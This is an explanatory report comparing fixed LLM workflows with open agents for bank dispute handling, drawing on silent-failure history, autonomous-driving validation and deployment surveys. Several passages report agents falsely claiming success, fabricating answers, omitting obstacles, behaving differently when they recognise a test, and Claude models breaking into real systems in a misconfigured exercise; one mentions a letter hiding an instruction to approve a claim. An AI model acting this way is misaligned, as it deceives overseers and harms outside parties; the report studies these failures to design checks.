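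The framework also covers failures and attacks, where the workflow has clearer advantages. If the model provider has an outage, staff using the workflow can fill in the forms by hand and let the code do the rest. With the agent, they would have to take over whole cases, unless the bank had kept the fixed workflow as a backup. A bank may also treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit. For example, a dishonest customer might hide an instruction in a letter telling the model to approve the claim. In the workflow, the worst result is a false entry on the form, but the agent could go on to make other calls, within the limits of its tools and the monitor.

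### State, Canadian, British and Singaporean supervisors

The OCC supervises only some American banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, often together with a federal agency, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers. Like the OCC's framework, the playbook is optional for examiners.

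Other countries' model risk rules cover more of this technology. Canada's guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model. The language model that reads dispute letters would therefore count as a model in Canada, whether it ran in a fixed workflow or an open agent loop.

The United Kingdom's rules, SS1/23, have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The rules cover models with qualitative output, so a model that sorts letters into categories could count. The British regulator also asks banks to consider applying parts of the rules to complex decision rules that aren't models but have a material effect on business decisions. Three yes/no checks are probably too simple to qualify, but a fixed workflow with hundreds of interacting branches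 might. SR 26-2 would exclude that workflow if it weren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

Singapore's financial regulator proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions, cover generative AI and agents, and call for controls in proportion to the risk of each use. Under that approach, as under the OCC's, the bank would have to assess both versions of its dispute system.

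## Silent failure on unforeseen cases

Tests, proofs and audits check a system against something people wrote down beforehand, such as a branch, a rule or a prescribed path. They offer the least protection in cases nobody anticipated, where a fixed workflow can fail silently by producing a wrong result that looks normal and raises no error.

### How an odd claim becomes a normal record

Suppose a woman's mother died in March, and a local gym charged her mother's card 40 in April. The woman writes to the bank to dispute the charge and attaches the death certificate. The designers of the fixed workflow never considered claims about dead customers. The model reads the letter correctly and fills in the form with an amount of 40, a domestic merchant and evidence attached. The code skips all three detours and settles the claim. The bank pays 40 into an account it should have frozen, addresses the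 confirmation to the dead woman and leaves the card active, so the gym charges it again in May.

Every part of the workflow did what its designers intended. Three yes/no questions sort every possible letter into eight groups, each with a path that ends in settlement. The death certificate counted as evidence because the form records only whether the customer attached something. The result includes an amount, a decision and a date, as it should, but its meaning is wrong.

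The usual checks would find nothing wrong either. The run follows one of the eight tested paths, the rule about a manager's review doesn't apply to a claim for 40, and a conformance check gives a perfect score.

Other programs fail this way through a default branch, which handles whatever the earlier conditions didn't match. Code might send fraud claims down one path, faulty-goods claims down another and all other claims down a third. The designers probably wrote the third path for another familiar kind of claim, such as late delivery, but the code also uses it for every kind they didn't foresee.

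### Antibiotics, spreadsheets and welfare debts

Expert systems were programs, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, that applied hundreds of if-then rules taken from specialists. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics. In a blind test on ten meningitis cases, published in 1979, experts rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% of those made by five specialists on Stanford's faculty.

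MYCIN did much worse outside the cases its builders had in mind. The AI researcher John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that it would prescribe only two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before then. Douglas Lenat, who had built rule-based programs, warned that a medical program asked about a rusty car might diagnose measles. MYCIN failed on such cases because its rules left out most of medicine and included no way to detect a case they didn't cover. A rigid order of steps wasn't the cause, since MYCIN chose each question by working backwards from the conclusion it was testing.

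In autumn 2020, Public Health England loaded positive COVID-19 test results from laboratories into templates in an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Each case took several rows, so a template had room for only about 1,400 cases. Once a template was full, the software left out the remaining cases and the process kept running. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases went missing from the national figures.

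The patients received their results, but contact tracers didn't learn about the cases in time. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later used the error as a natural experiment and estimated that proper contact tracing was associated with 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over the following six weeks.

Bad data handling caused this failure, and managers share the blame for running a national system on such a format. An agent using the same templates could have lost the same rows. A simple invariant would have helped: the number of cases loaded must equal the number the laboratories sent. A developer can write that check without knowing about row limits, and it also catches losses from other causes.

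Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme used annual totals from the tax office. If a recipient didn't supply pay records to explain a mismatch, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their total earnings of $13,000 average $500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the software calculates that this person was overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It raises a debt of $2,600 against someone who reported everything correctly. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, so a test on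 typical employees would have found no fault.

In 2021, an Australian judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The designers could have foreseen the problem, because irregular earnings are common among people who claim benefits, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. A royal commission reported in 2023 on how the scheme had continued despite such warnings. So the main cause was bad management. The fixed rule made the damage worse by repeating one error hundreds of thousands of times, and by using the average whenever someone didn't reply. The failure was silent only inside the agency, where the scheme looked normal, while many of the people who got the letters complained.

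Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats a person's clicks and typing in existing programs, so a redesigned screen can break it. The best counts of such breakage come from a related technique, recorded tests of websites. In 2016, Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella examined 453 versions of web applications and found 1,065 points where a recorded test broke, mostly because the script could no longer find a button or field. These failures can fairly be blamed on rigid control flow, but they are not silent, because a script that can't find a button stops.

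Data changes are more dangerous. If someone inserts a column into a table, a script that copies the third column will keep running but copy the wrong figures. A count of broken scripts doesn't include such cases.

### Sending unrecognised cases to a person

Designers can have the workflow send every case to a person unless it matches a listed type. The bank could list late deliveries, faulty goods and wrong amounts, and let the model that reads the letter answer "none of these". The claim about the gym would then probably reach a member of staff, and code would still determine every step. But the model might classify a charge to a dead woman's card as a wrong amount. Staff would also have to read some ordinary letters that the model couldn't classify.

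Deployed workflows already contain such exits. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* describes one that tracks invoices. A model extracts the vendor and the amounts, and code then repairs the format, checks for duplicates, matches the invoice against a database and sends some invoices to manual review. In another, an approval request goes to a manager if nobody answers it in time. Robodebt would have done far less harm if it had handled missing replies this way.

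A duplicate check would also have stopped the bank from refunding two joint account holders for the same payment, but somebody has to think of duplicates before writing that check. The invoice workflow's other checks mostly test whether the extracted data are well formed and match existing records. The gym claim would pass those, because the amount, the merchant and the account are all real.

### Pipelines and agents on the same tasks

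An agent reads the whole letter and the bank's policy before it chooses a step, so it has a chance to notice that the customer is dead. Researchers would have to test a fixed workflow and an agent on the same odd cases, with the same model, to find out whether agents do notice such facts.

In an early comparison on ordinary cases of software repair in 2024, a fixed pipeline called Agentless repaired 32% of 300 bugs from open-source projects, more than any open-source agent at the time. It always located the faulty code, wrote a repair and tested it, in that order. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still cites Agentless as evidence that a fixed pipeline repairs software better than an agent that plans its own work.

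Newer models have overturned that ranking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of a checked set of 500 similar problems in an agent loop. The two results come from different models and different selections of bugs, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the loop. The most likely explanation is that models in 2024 often lost track of what they were doing in long tasks, and the pipeline prevented this, but stronger models need less of that help.

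*StructureClaw* (2026) provides contrary evidence from structural engineering. It tested nine models on 50 standard tasks, such as analysing a frame under load, with three attempts at each. With a generic set-up, 22.0% of the 1,350 attempts met every requirement, compared with 82.9% with a workflow configuration built for the field. Every model improved. However, the configuration also changed other things, including how the system routed requests, what guidance the model received and how the system validated results, so the gain can't be credited to the order of steps. The experiment also found that checking only whether the expected output files existed overstated how often the work was right.

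Lwin and Kumar's translation experiment isolates control flow much better, and the two designs were nearly equal in it. Liu and colleagues compared open loops only with workflows that a model had written.

None of these experiments directly tested whether fixed workflows fail silently on unforeseen cases. Each bug report describes a new bug, but Agentless's designers built it for bug reports, so they had foreseen that kind of case. To test the objection directly, researchers would freeze a workflow, have people who hadn't seen it write unusual cases, and count both the wrong results and the needless referrals to staff. They would need the second count because an agent that referred every case would produce no wrong results.

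The best evidence that agents notice what fixed pipelines miss comes from real-world use. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent platform at the Chinese technology company Tencent that works on product recommendation systems. Staff set a weight for each item to make it appear more or less often. The agent divided each item's final score by its predicted click rate to recover the weight the live system was actually using. One item's weight was 67 times lower than the value staff had configured. Nothing had crashed, and the configuration screen showed the intended number.

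In another part of the business, a check of the incoming data found three faults at once that would have silently corrupted a model's training. Ao and colleagues hadn't designed the platform to find mismatched weights, and they describe the discovery as a by-product of having an agent close to the live system. But they ran no comparison without the agent, and an ordinary script could do the same division every night once someone had thought of it.

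### When agents report success after failing

Agents can fail silently in their own way, by telling the user that a job is done when it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of these failures (36% of failures and about 6% of all conversations), the agent's last message claimed success, for example by announcing a refund when the database contained none.

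False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also inspect and change things such as phone settings, and so can find out whether a repair worked. This may explain the lower share, but the telecom tasks differ in other ways too, and Advani doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. The share also varied widely between models. It was highest for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model with extended reasoning, at 79% of its failures.

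The labels are somewhat rough. Advani's software searched the last message of each failed conversation for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled", and human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of its labels in a sample. The method doesn't distinguish an agent that reported a refund it never made from one that refunded the wrong amount and reported it truthfully, though both are silent failures for the customer.

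Agents show the same behaviour under unusual conditions. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools. The agents recovered and answered correctly in 19% to 68% of the faulty runs, and in 6% to 26% they gave a specific, confident answer that they had never obtained. They usually fabricated answers after accepting faulty data the first time they saw it, before any retry, much as the fixed workflow accepted a death certificate as a receipt.

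Developers have made progress on this problem, but not steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simple test in which a task needs a search tool that isn't working. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a test of misleading reports about coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times as high as GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and ran both tests without the instructions that its products normally include, so the results don't show how often users encounter the problem.

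The trend reversed two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the main findings of OpenAI's November system card for the two models. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its reports in ordinary use could be better or worse than those in the tests.

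An obstacle left out of an agent's report can be harder to spot than a false statement. Suppose the agent version of the dispute system can't open a customer's receipt and settles the claim anyway. If it writes "I checked the receipt", an auditor can compare that sentence with the log. If it writes only "I settled the claim", the auditor has no false statement to find, because the sentence is true.

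### Which silent failures are easier to find

A fixed workflow's silent failures are hard to discover but easy to trace. Gym claims raise no alarm, however many arrive, because they all follow the normal path. Once a relative complains, the bank knows that the workflow has mishandled every such claim since its release, and it can search the stored letters for death certificates. Similarly, Public Health England could recover all of its missing cases within days of noticing the row limit.

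An agent's failures are more scattered. Suppose the agent refers 90 of 100 claims about dead customers to a manager and wrongly settles the other ten. This is far better than the workflow's result, and the bank learns from the 90 referrals that this kind of claim exists. But the agent may have made the ten errors through different sequences of steps, and changing the prompt to fix one error doesn't guarantee that it will prevent the others.

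Ordinary code can also catch some failures easily by comparing the agent's report with its log. If the agent reports a refund but the log has no successful call to the settlement tool, the report is false. The bank could also have code write the confirmation from the tool's result, as the fixed workflow does. Neither remedy would help with the gym claim, because that refund really happened.

Using another model as the judge works less well. Advani scored judges by how often they rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Across five models and several kinds of prompt, no judge exceeded 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple statistical classifier that counted words and word pairs reached 0.83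 on tasks it hadn't seen.

In a separate set of runs with older models such as GPT-4o, agents often read data without changing anything and then recorded a success. The judges scored at most 0.54 on these runs, even though one version of the prompt included an explanation that reading data alone can't complete a task that requires a change. A few lines of code can check whether a log contains any changes.

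Even a good warning may not stop an agent from passing on a wrong result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied online services that return a plausible but wrong answer without reporting an error. A consistency check can expose some of these answers. For example, if an agent asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions, the correct answer can't be larger than the number that meet the first.

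A model given the results of such checks flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without one. If one run in a hundred has a fault, 10,000 runs produce about 82 correct flags and 1,376 false ones, so about one flag in 18 is correct. Staff who have to investigate every flag may soon stop looking closely.

When agents received a plain warning that a result had failed the check, they still reported it in 64.4% of runs, although many mentioned the warning and expressed less confidence. Outcomes depended much less on the model when the surrounding code decided what to do. If a result failed again, the code withheld it when the check was exact, but only attached a warning when the check was a learned pattern that might itself be wrong. This design fixes the control flow at the one point where the agents' judgement was unreliable and leaves the rest of the loop open.

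Passing tests are weak evidence that no silent failures remain. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks, in which generated code passed its tests despite security faults. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and has 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. The most dangerous failures were those in which a model turned an error message into a fluent story for the user. Most incidents triggered none of the checks, and a person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The study covers only one system, and its count can't include failures that nobody has noticed.

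## Unknown hazards and scenario testing, from driving to agents

The bank's workflow mishandled the gym claim although every part of it worked as designed. Carmakers have had a standard for this kind of failure since June 2022. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers harm from vehicle functions that have no fault but aren't good enough for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a software bug.

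Sometimes the technology isn't capable enough, as in one of ISO's examples, where an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes on a highway. In other cases the specification has a gap. A car may mishandle an uncommon road sign that its specification leaves out, just as the bank's workflow didn't account for customers who had died. Backup parts, a common remedy for faults, don't solve either problem. As the software company itemis points out, a second camera of the same type has the same weakness as the first.

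### Four areas of scenarios

A scenario is a short sequence of events on the road, such as a truck dropping a ladder and the next car swerving. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether people know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

| | The vehicle handles it safely | The vehicle handles it dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car ahead brakes on a dry road, and tests show that the vehicle stops in time | Low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it |
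| **Unknown** | A kite lands on the road, which nobody considered, and the vehicle slows down | A truck carries a picture of an empty road on its back doors, which nobody considered, and the vehicle doesn't brake |

Examples of unknown scenarios can only come from hindsight or imagination, because writing one down makes it known.

Engineers try to shrink both dangerous areas. They can deal with a known danger by improving the function or restricting its use. They have to find an unknown danger first, which the simulation company Ansys describes as the priority. Restricting use also removes dangers that nobody has found, so a car that never drives at night avoids even the night-time failures that engineers haven't foreseen.

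### Testing by scenario

Suppose a company wants to validate a system that drives on freeways. Scenario-based validation has six stages.

1. Define the operating domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Here it might be mapped freeways, at up to 65 mph, by day or night, without snow.
2. Build a catalogue of scenarios within that domain, including a lane closure marked with cones.
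3. Vary the details of each scenario. Five cone spacings, three light levels, four speeds, and the presence or absence of a police car give 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 120 versions of the closure.
4. Run the versions in a simulator, and add more versions around those that go badly.
5. Drive on test tracks and public roads, partly to check the simulator and partly to meet situations missing from the catalogue.
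6. Monitor the vehicles after release, and add each new kind of incident to the catalogue.

The company also needs a target that tells it when to stop, such as a certain number of hours without dangerous behaviour.

*Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, includes 125 test cases that span urban, suburban, mountain and highway driving and 14 categories of road hazard, such as worn lane markings and misleading signs. Language-model agents helped combine hazards, for example by adding dense fog or a pedestrian stepping out of a blind spot. Other tools search for failures automatically. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) cites an evolutionary algorithm that found obstacle-avoidance failures manual and random testing often miss.

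Such tools are useful because even large recordings of ordinary driving are unlikely to contain rare, high-risk events (*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But a generator that combines 14 categories of hazard can't produce a fifteenth. Finding a new category requires driving on real roads, which raises the question of how much is enough.

### The 275 million miles

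Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, answered this for deaths. They work at RAND, an American research institute. In 2013, according to RAND, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three's formula, with n miles in place of test runs and the human death rate as p, gives the distance a driverless fleet must cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers:

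(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death during the test would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Testing for injuries takes fewer miles because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles.

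Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. That was too few even for the injury test, so the RAND researchers urged the industry to find other ways to show that the cars were safe.

### Waymo's miles and a closed freeway

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has now covered almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

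An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026), so a safety record from one operating domain is a poor guide to another.

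On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

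The ban is compatible with the crash record because a car can drive into a closure many times before it hits a worker, so a crash rate averaged over all miles is a poor measure of this danger. The danger was also already known. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause and corrective changes, and freeway rides had resumed gradually from late July, but the department found that the cars kept entering construction zones. Finding the dangerous scenario hadn't made the cars safe in it, so the regulator shrank the operating domain. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets. To return to freeways, it has to show that its cars can handle specific hazards, including construction zones and emergency vehicles, rather than just accumulate more miles.

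Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the 270 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula, however, assumes a constant failure rate.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The mileage formula needs a kind of harm that someone can name and count. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind nobody has met. As Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, write it, the estimate is

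chance of something new ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of cases so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a bank reads 200 dispute letters and sorts them by subject. It finds 80 about late deliveries, 60 about faulty goods, 40 about wrong amounts and 15 about duplicate charges. The other five are each the only one of their kind, such as a letter about a dead customer's card. The chance that the next letter will be of a new kind is about 5/200, or 2.5%. If the bank receives 300,000 letters a year, about 7,500 would be of kinds missing from the sample.

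If you take one letter out of the pile at random, its kind will be missing from the other 199 only if that letter was the sole example, which is true of five letters in the 200. The next letter to arrive is in nearly the same position, so the chance that it is of a new kind is also about five in 200.

The answer depends on how finely the bank sorts, because if it counted every merchant as a separate kind, far more kinds would appear only once. Pal and colleagues show the effect with 1,533 recordings of people's movements from wearable sensors. They sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The estimated share of real use with too few examples rose, although the recordings were the same. The formula also treats every new kind alike, whether the system would handle it well or badly.

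### Counting new failures in agents

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the idea to agents by counting only new kinds of failure. Their method also stays valid however often the tester recalculates the bound. With an ordinary 95% bound, a tester who recalculates after every session and stops as soon as the result is acceptable will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

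It works like a bet in which the tester starts with a stake of 1. Suppose the tester wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in a session is below 10%. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1.1, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the chance is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. If the chance is higher, the tester loses on average. In either case, the probability of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the tester can therefore stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

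This takes 32 sessions if no new failures appear, and each new kind of failure adds about 24. Li and colleagues combine many bet sizes and starting points so that a run of new failures early on doesn't ruin the bettor.

Li and colleagues tried the method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model had helped sort the failures into 538 categories. The chance of a new kind of failure started at about 15%, and certifying that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. That is a lot of testing for a weak assurance, since up to one session in ten could still bring a new kind of failure. This is partly because the categories were so narrow. At most 1,033 sessions had failed, so each category held fewer than two failures on average. With broader categories, new kinds of failure would have run out sooner. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how the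 categories are defined. They also note that the method doesn't account for how severe a failure is, so a rare catastrophe counts the same as a rare nuisance.

The guarantee requires test cases that resemble actual use, or that differ from it in a known way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) got such cases from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

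The forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 replies and 35.2 observed. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

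Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. These differences matter more for agents, whose tool results change with the outside world. The main forecasts excluded OpenAI's coding agent, so they are based mostly on chat, where the problem is milder.

### What an agent's operating domain would be

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes that AI systems in general should have operating domains. It cites aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

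For the dispute agent, the domain might be letters in English or German, claims up to 5,000, listed kinds of complaint, the six tools, one version of the model and of the bank's policy, and a manager on duty. The domain can also include limits on what the system is permitted to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a robot that is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed to at certain hours. In that design, leaving the domain cancels every guarantee that depends on it.

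The system also has to detect when it leaves its domain. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) defines domains for agents at large research facilities by sample types, energy ranges and movement limits, and returns control to people when an agent is outside its domain. Instruments can measure energy and movement, a car can use a map to identify a freeway, and code can check the amount of a claim. But recognising that a letter is about a dead customer requires reading it, so the bank would depend on the same model that might misunderstand the letter.

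Some agents have almost no limits on their operating domain. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts an airline's support agent, which may have only reservation tools, with general-purpose agents that watch a screen and control the keyboard and mouse. The closest parallel in driving is Level 5, which is full automation with an unlimited operating domain.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends agents for problems with many rare kinds of input, provided that people can supervise and override the agents. But these problems also have the operating domains that are hardest to describe and the Good–Turing estimates that fall most slowly.

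### An exercise connected to the real internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which unplanned test conditions led to harm. Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to find hidden text on a fictional company's machine. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. None of the instructions listed the systems in the exercise.

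Anthropic had run many security exercises before, but never one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. It has since added tests of this kind and expects that other gaps remain. The harm came from both a fault in the set-up and a model that behaved badly when the fault occurred, so a catalogue of scenarios for agents has to include failures of the barriers around them.

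The condition is difficult to reproduce because any safe reproduction is a simulation. Unlike an emergency brake on a test track, a model may correctly conclude that it is in a simulation and behave differently than it would on the real internet. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem for chat. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in these replays as in ordinary use.

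### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Agents also face people trying to make them fail. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which have their own standard. Good–Turing estimation assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, but these people can change which cases arrive. If a dishonest customer discovers a letter that always gets a refund, that letter can go from one case in 10,000 to hundreds of cases in a week.

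Incident rates also depend on the unit of exposure. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers by the mile, but there is no agreed equivalent for agents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six runs that had attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found seven such runs, or one in 69 million. Both rates describe almost the same events. Counting hours would give a third rate, since each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

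Self-driving cars and agents differ only in degree in how often their software changes, as Reimer's remark about Waymo shows. But Waymo controls its own software, while a bank that rents a model may not know when the model has changed. Williams and colleagues' conversations came from four model releases in about eight months. At that rate, a bank that needed a year to collect enough cases would be measuring a mixture of models.

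### Whether fixed workflows escape the problem

A fixed workflow has unknown unsafe scenarios too. The gym claim was one until a relative complained. Customers send the same letters to either version of the dispute system, so using fixed steps doesn't make strange letters any rarer.

The fixed workflow does limit what a strange letter can cause. It can only take one of eight paths, and changing the model can't add another, so tests of the code remain valid when the model changes. The operating domain is also easier to state, because the designers had to decide what the form contains and what each branch is for. The bank can restrict an agent's reach as well, but in both designs the restriction has to work. Anthropic believes that isolating its exercises from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents, but that isolation failed.

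An easily stated domain can also hide what lies outside it. Suppose the bank runs its 200 letters through the fixed workflow, sorts them by the path they took, and finds at least two letters on every path. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero, because no path appeared exactly once. That is correct for paths, since the workflow has only eight and all of them have been seen. But the letter about the dead customer's card is among those 200, counted as another small domestic claim with evidence attached.

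## How deployed systems limit autonomy

Companies deployed agents before anyone knew how many kinds of failure remained undiscovered. Most limited the risk by keeping runs short and having people check the results. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of these limits in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. All 20 teams had systems in production or final pilots, and the main survey results cover the 86 responses about such systems. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

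| Finding | Result | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The team sets the sequence of tasks in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| The agent explores without constraints | 1 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team has no set of test tasks with expected answers | 15 of 20 | Interviews |
| A person steps in after at most 10 steps | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| A person steps in after fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
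| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another model judges the outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |

The paper's abstract says "at most 10" steps, while the body says "fewer than 10".

Most of the 16 structured systems are only partly fixed. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and identifies risks, in that order, but the model decides how to complete each task. Only one agent explores freely. It moves code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, and its changes must pass automated checks.

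The step counts measure how long an agent works before a person intervenes, not who chooses the steps. An open agent loop that stops for approval after every four tool calls would count towards the 47%. The 68% figure therefore shows that short runs are common, not that 68% of systems are fixed workflows.

### Why teams kept agents on a short lead

The interviewed teams mainly wanted reliability. They limited the number of steps because their problems were complex, the model's planning varied between runs, and long runs were too slow. Fixed sequences also gave experts clear points to check the work, and often copied an existing business process.

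Many of the teams' other precautions would work equally well in an open loop. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. Three used sandboxes, and one put a layer of its own functions between the agent and the live system. Another gave the agent the same permissions as its user but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

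Switching to a newer, more capable model sometimes broke working agents, because developers had fitted their prompts, surrounding code and tests to the old model's behavior. One team, whose agent assists with software development, had to keep old models running alongside new ones. Some teams also avoided training models on their own data because they would have to repeat the training after each upgrade.

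Few respondents named regulation as their main challenge. Of the 29 who ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance, which includes reliability, first. Five people (17%) chose compliance and user trust, and one (3%) chose transparency and governance. Regulated industries were well represented in the survey, with finance and banking making up 44% of the systems for which respondents named a field. The drug and banking rules described earlier also give companies little direct reason to prefer fixed steps, because those rules depend on the kind of model and the consequences of failure.

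Rules may still have had an effect despite their low ranking. Five of the interviewed teams said that fitting agents into older systems, with their existing security and compliance requirements, had limited what the agents could do or where the team could use them. A survey of deployed systems also leaves out any project that a compliance department stopped.

### How far the survey can be trusted

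The researchers first interviewed teams they knew at large technology companies, then expanded to others. They recruited survey respondents through agent-building events, an online course and social media. Even if the 20 interviewed teams were a random sample, 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 58% to 92%. All the answers are self-reported, and the researchers did not inspect the systems.

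The survey predates the models of 2026, and the models that teams named most often (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3) have since been superseded. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) interprets the short runs as a response to models that weren't yet reliable enough to work alone for long, in which case the limits should loosen as models improve. Pan and colleagues think human checks could remain as a deliberate design choice. Because the survey covers only one period, it can't show whether the limits will loosen as models improve.

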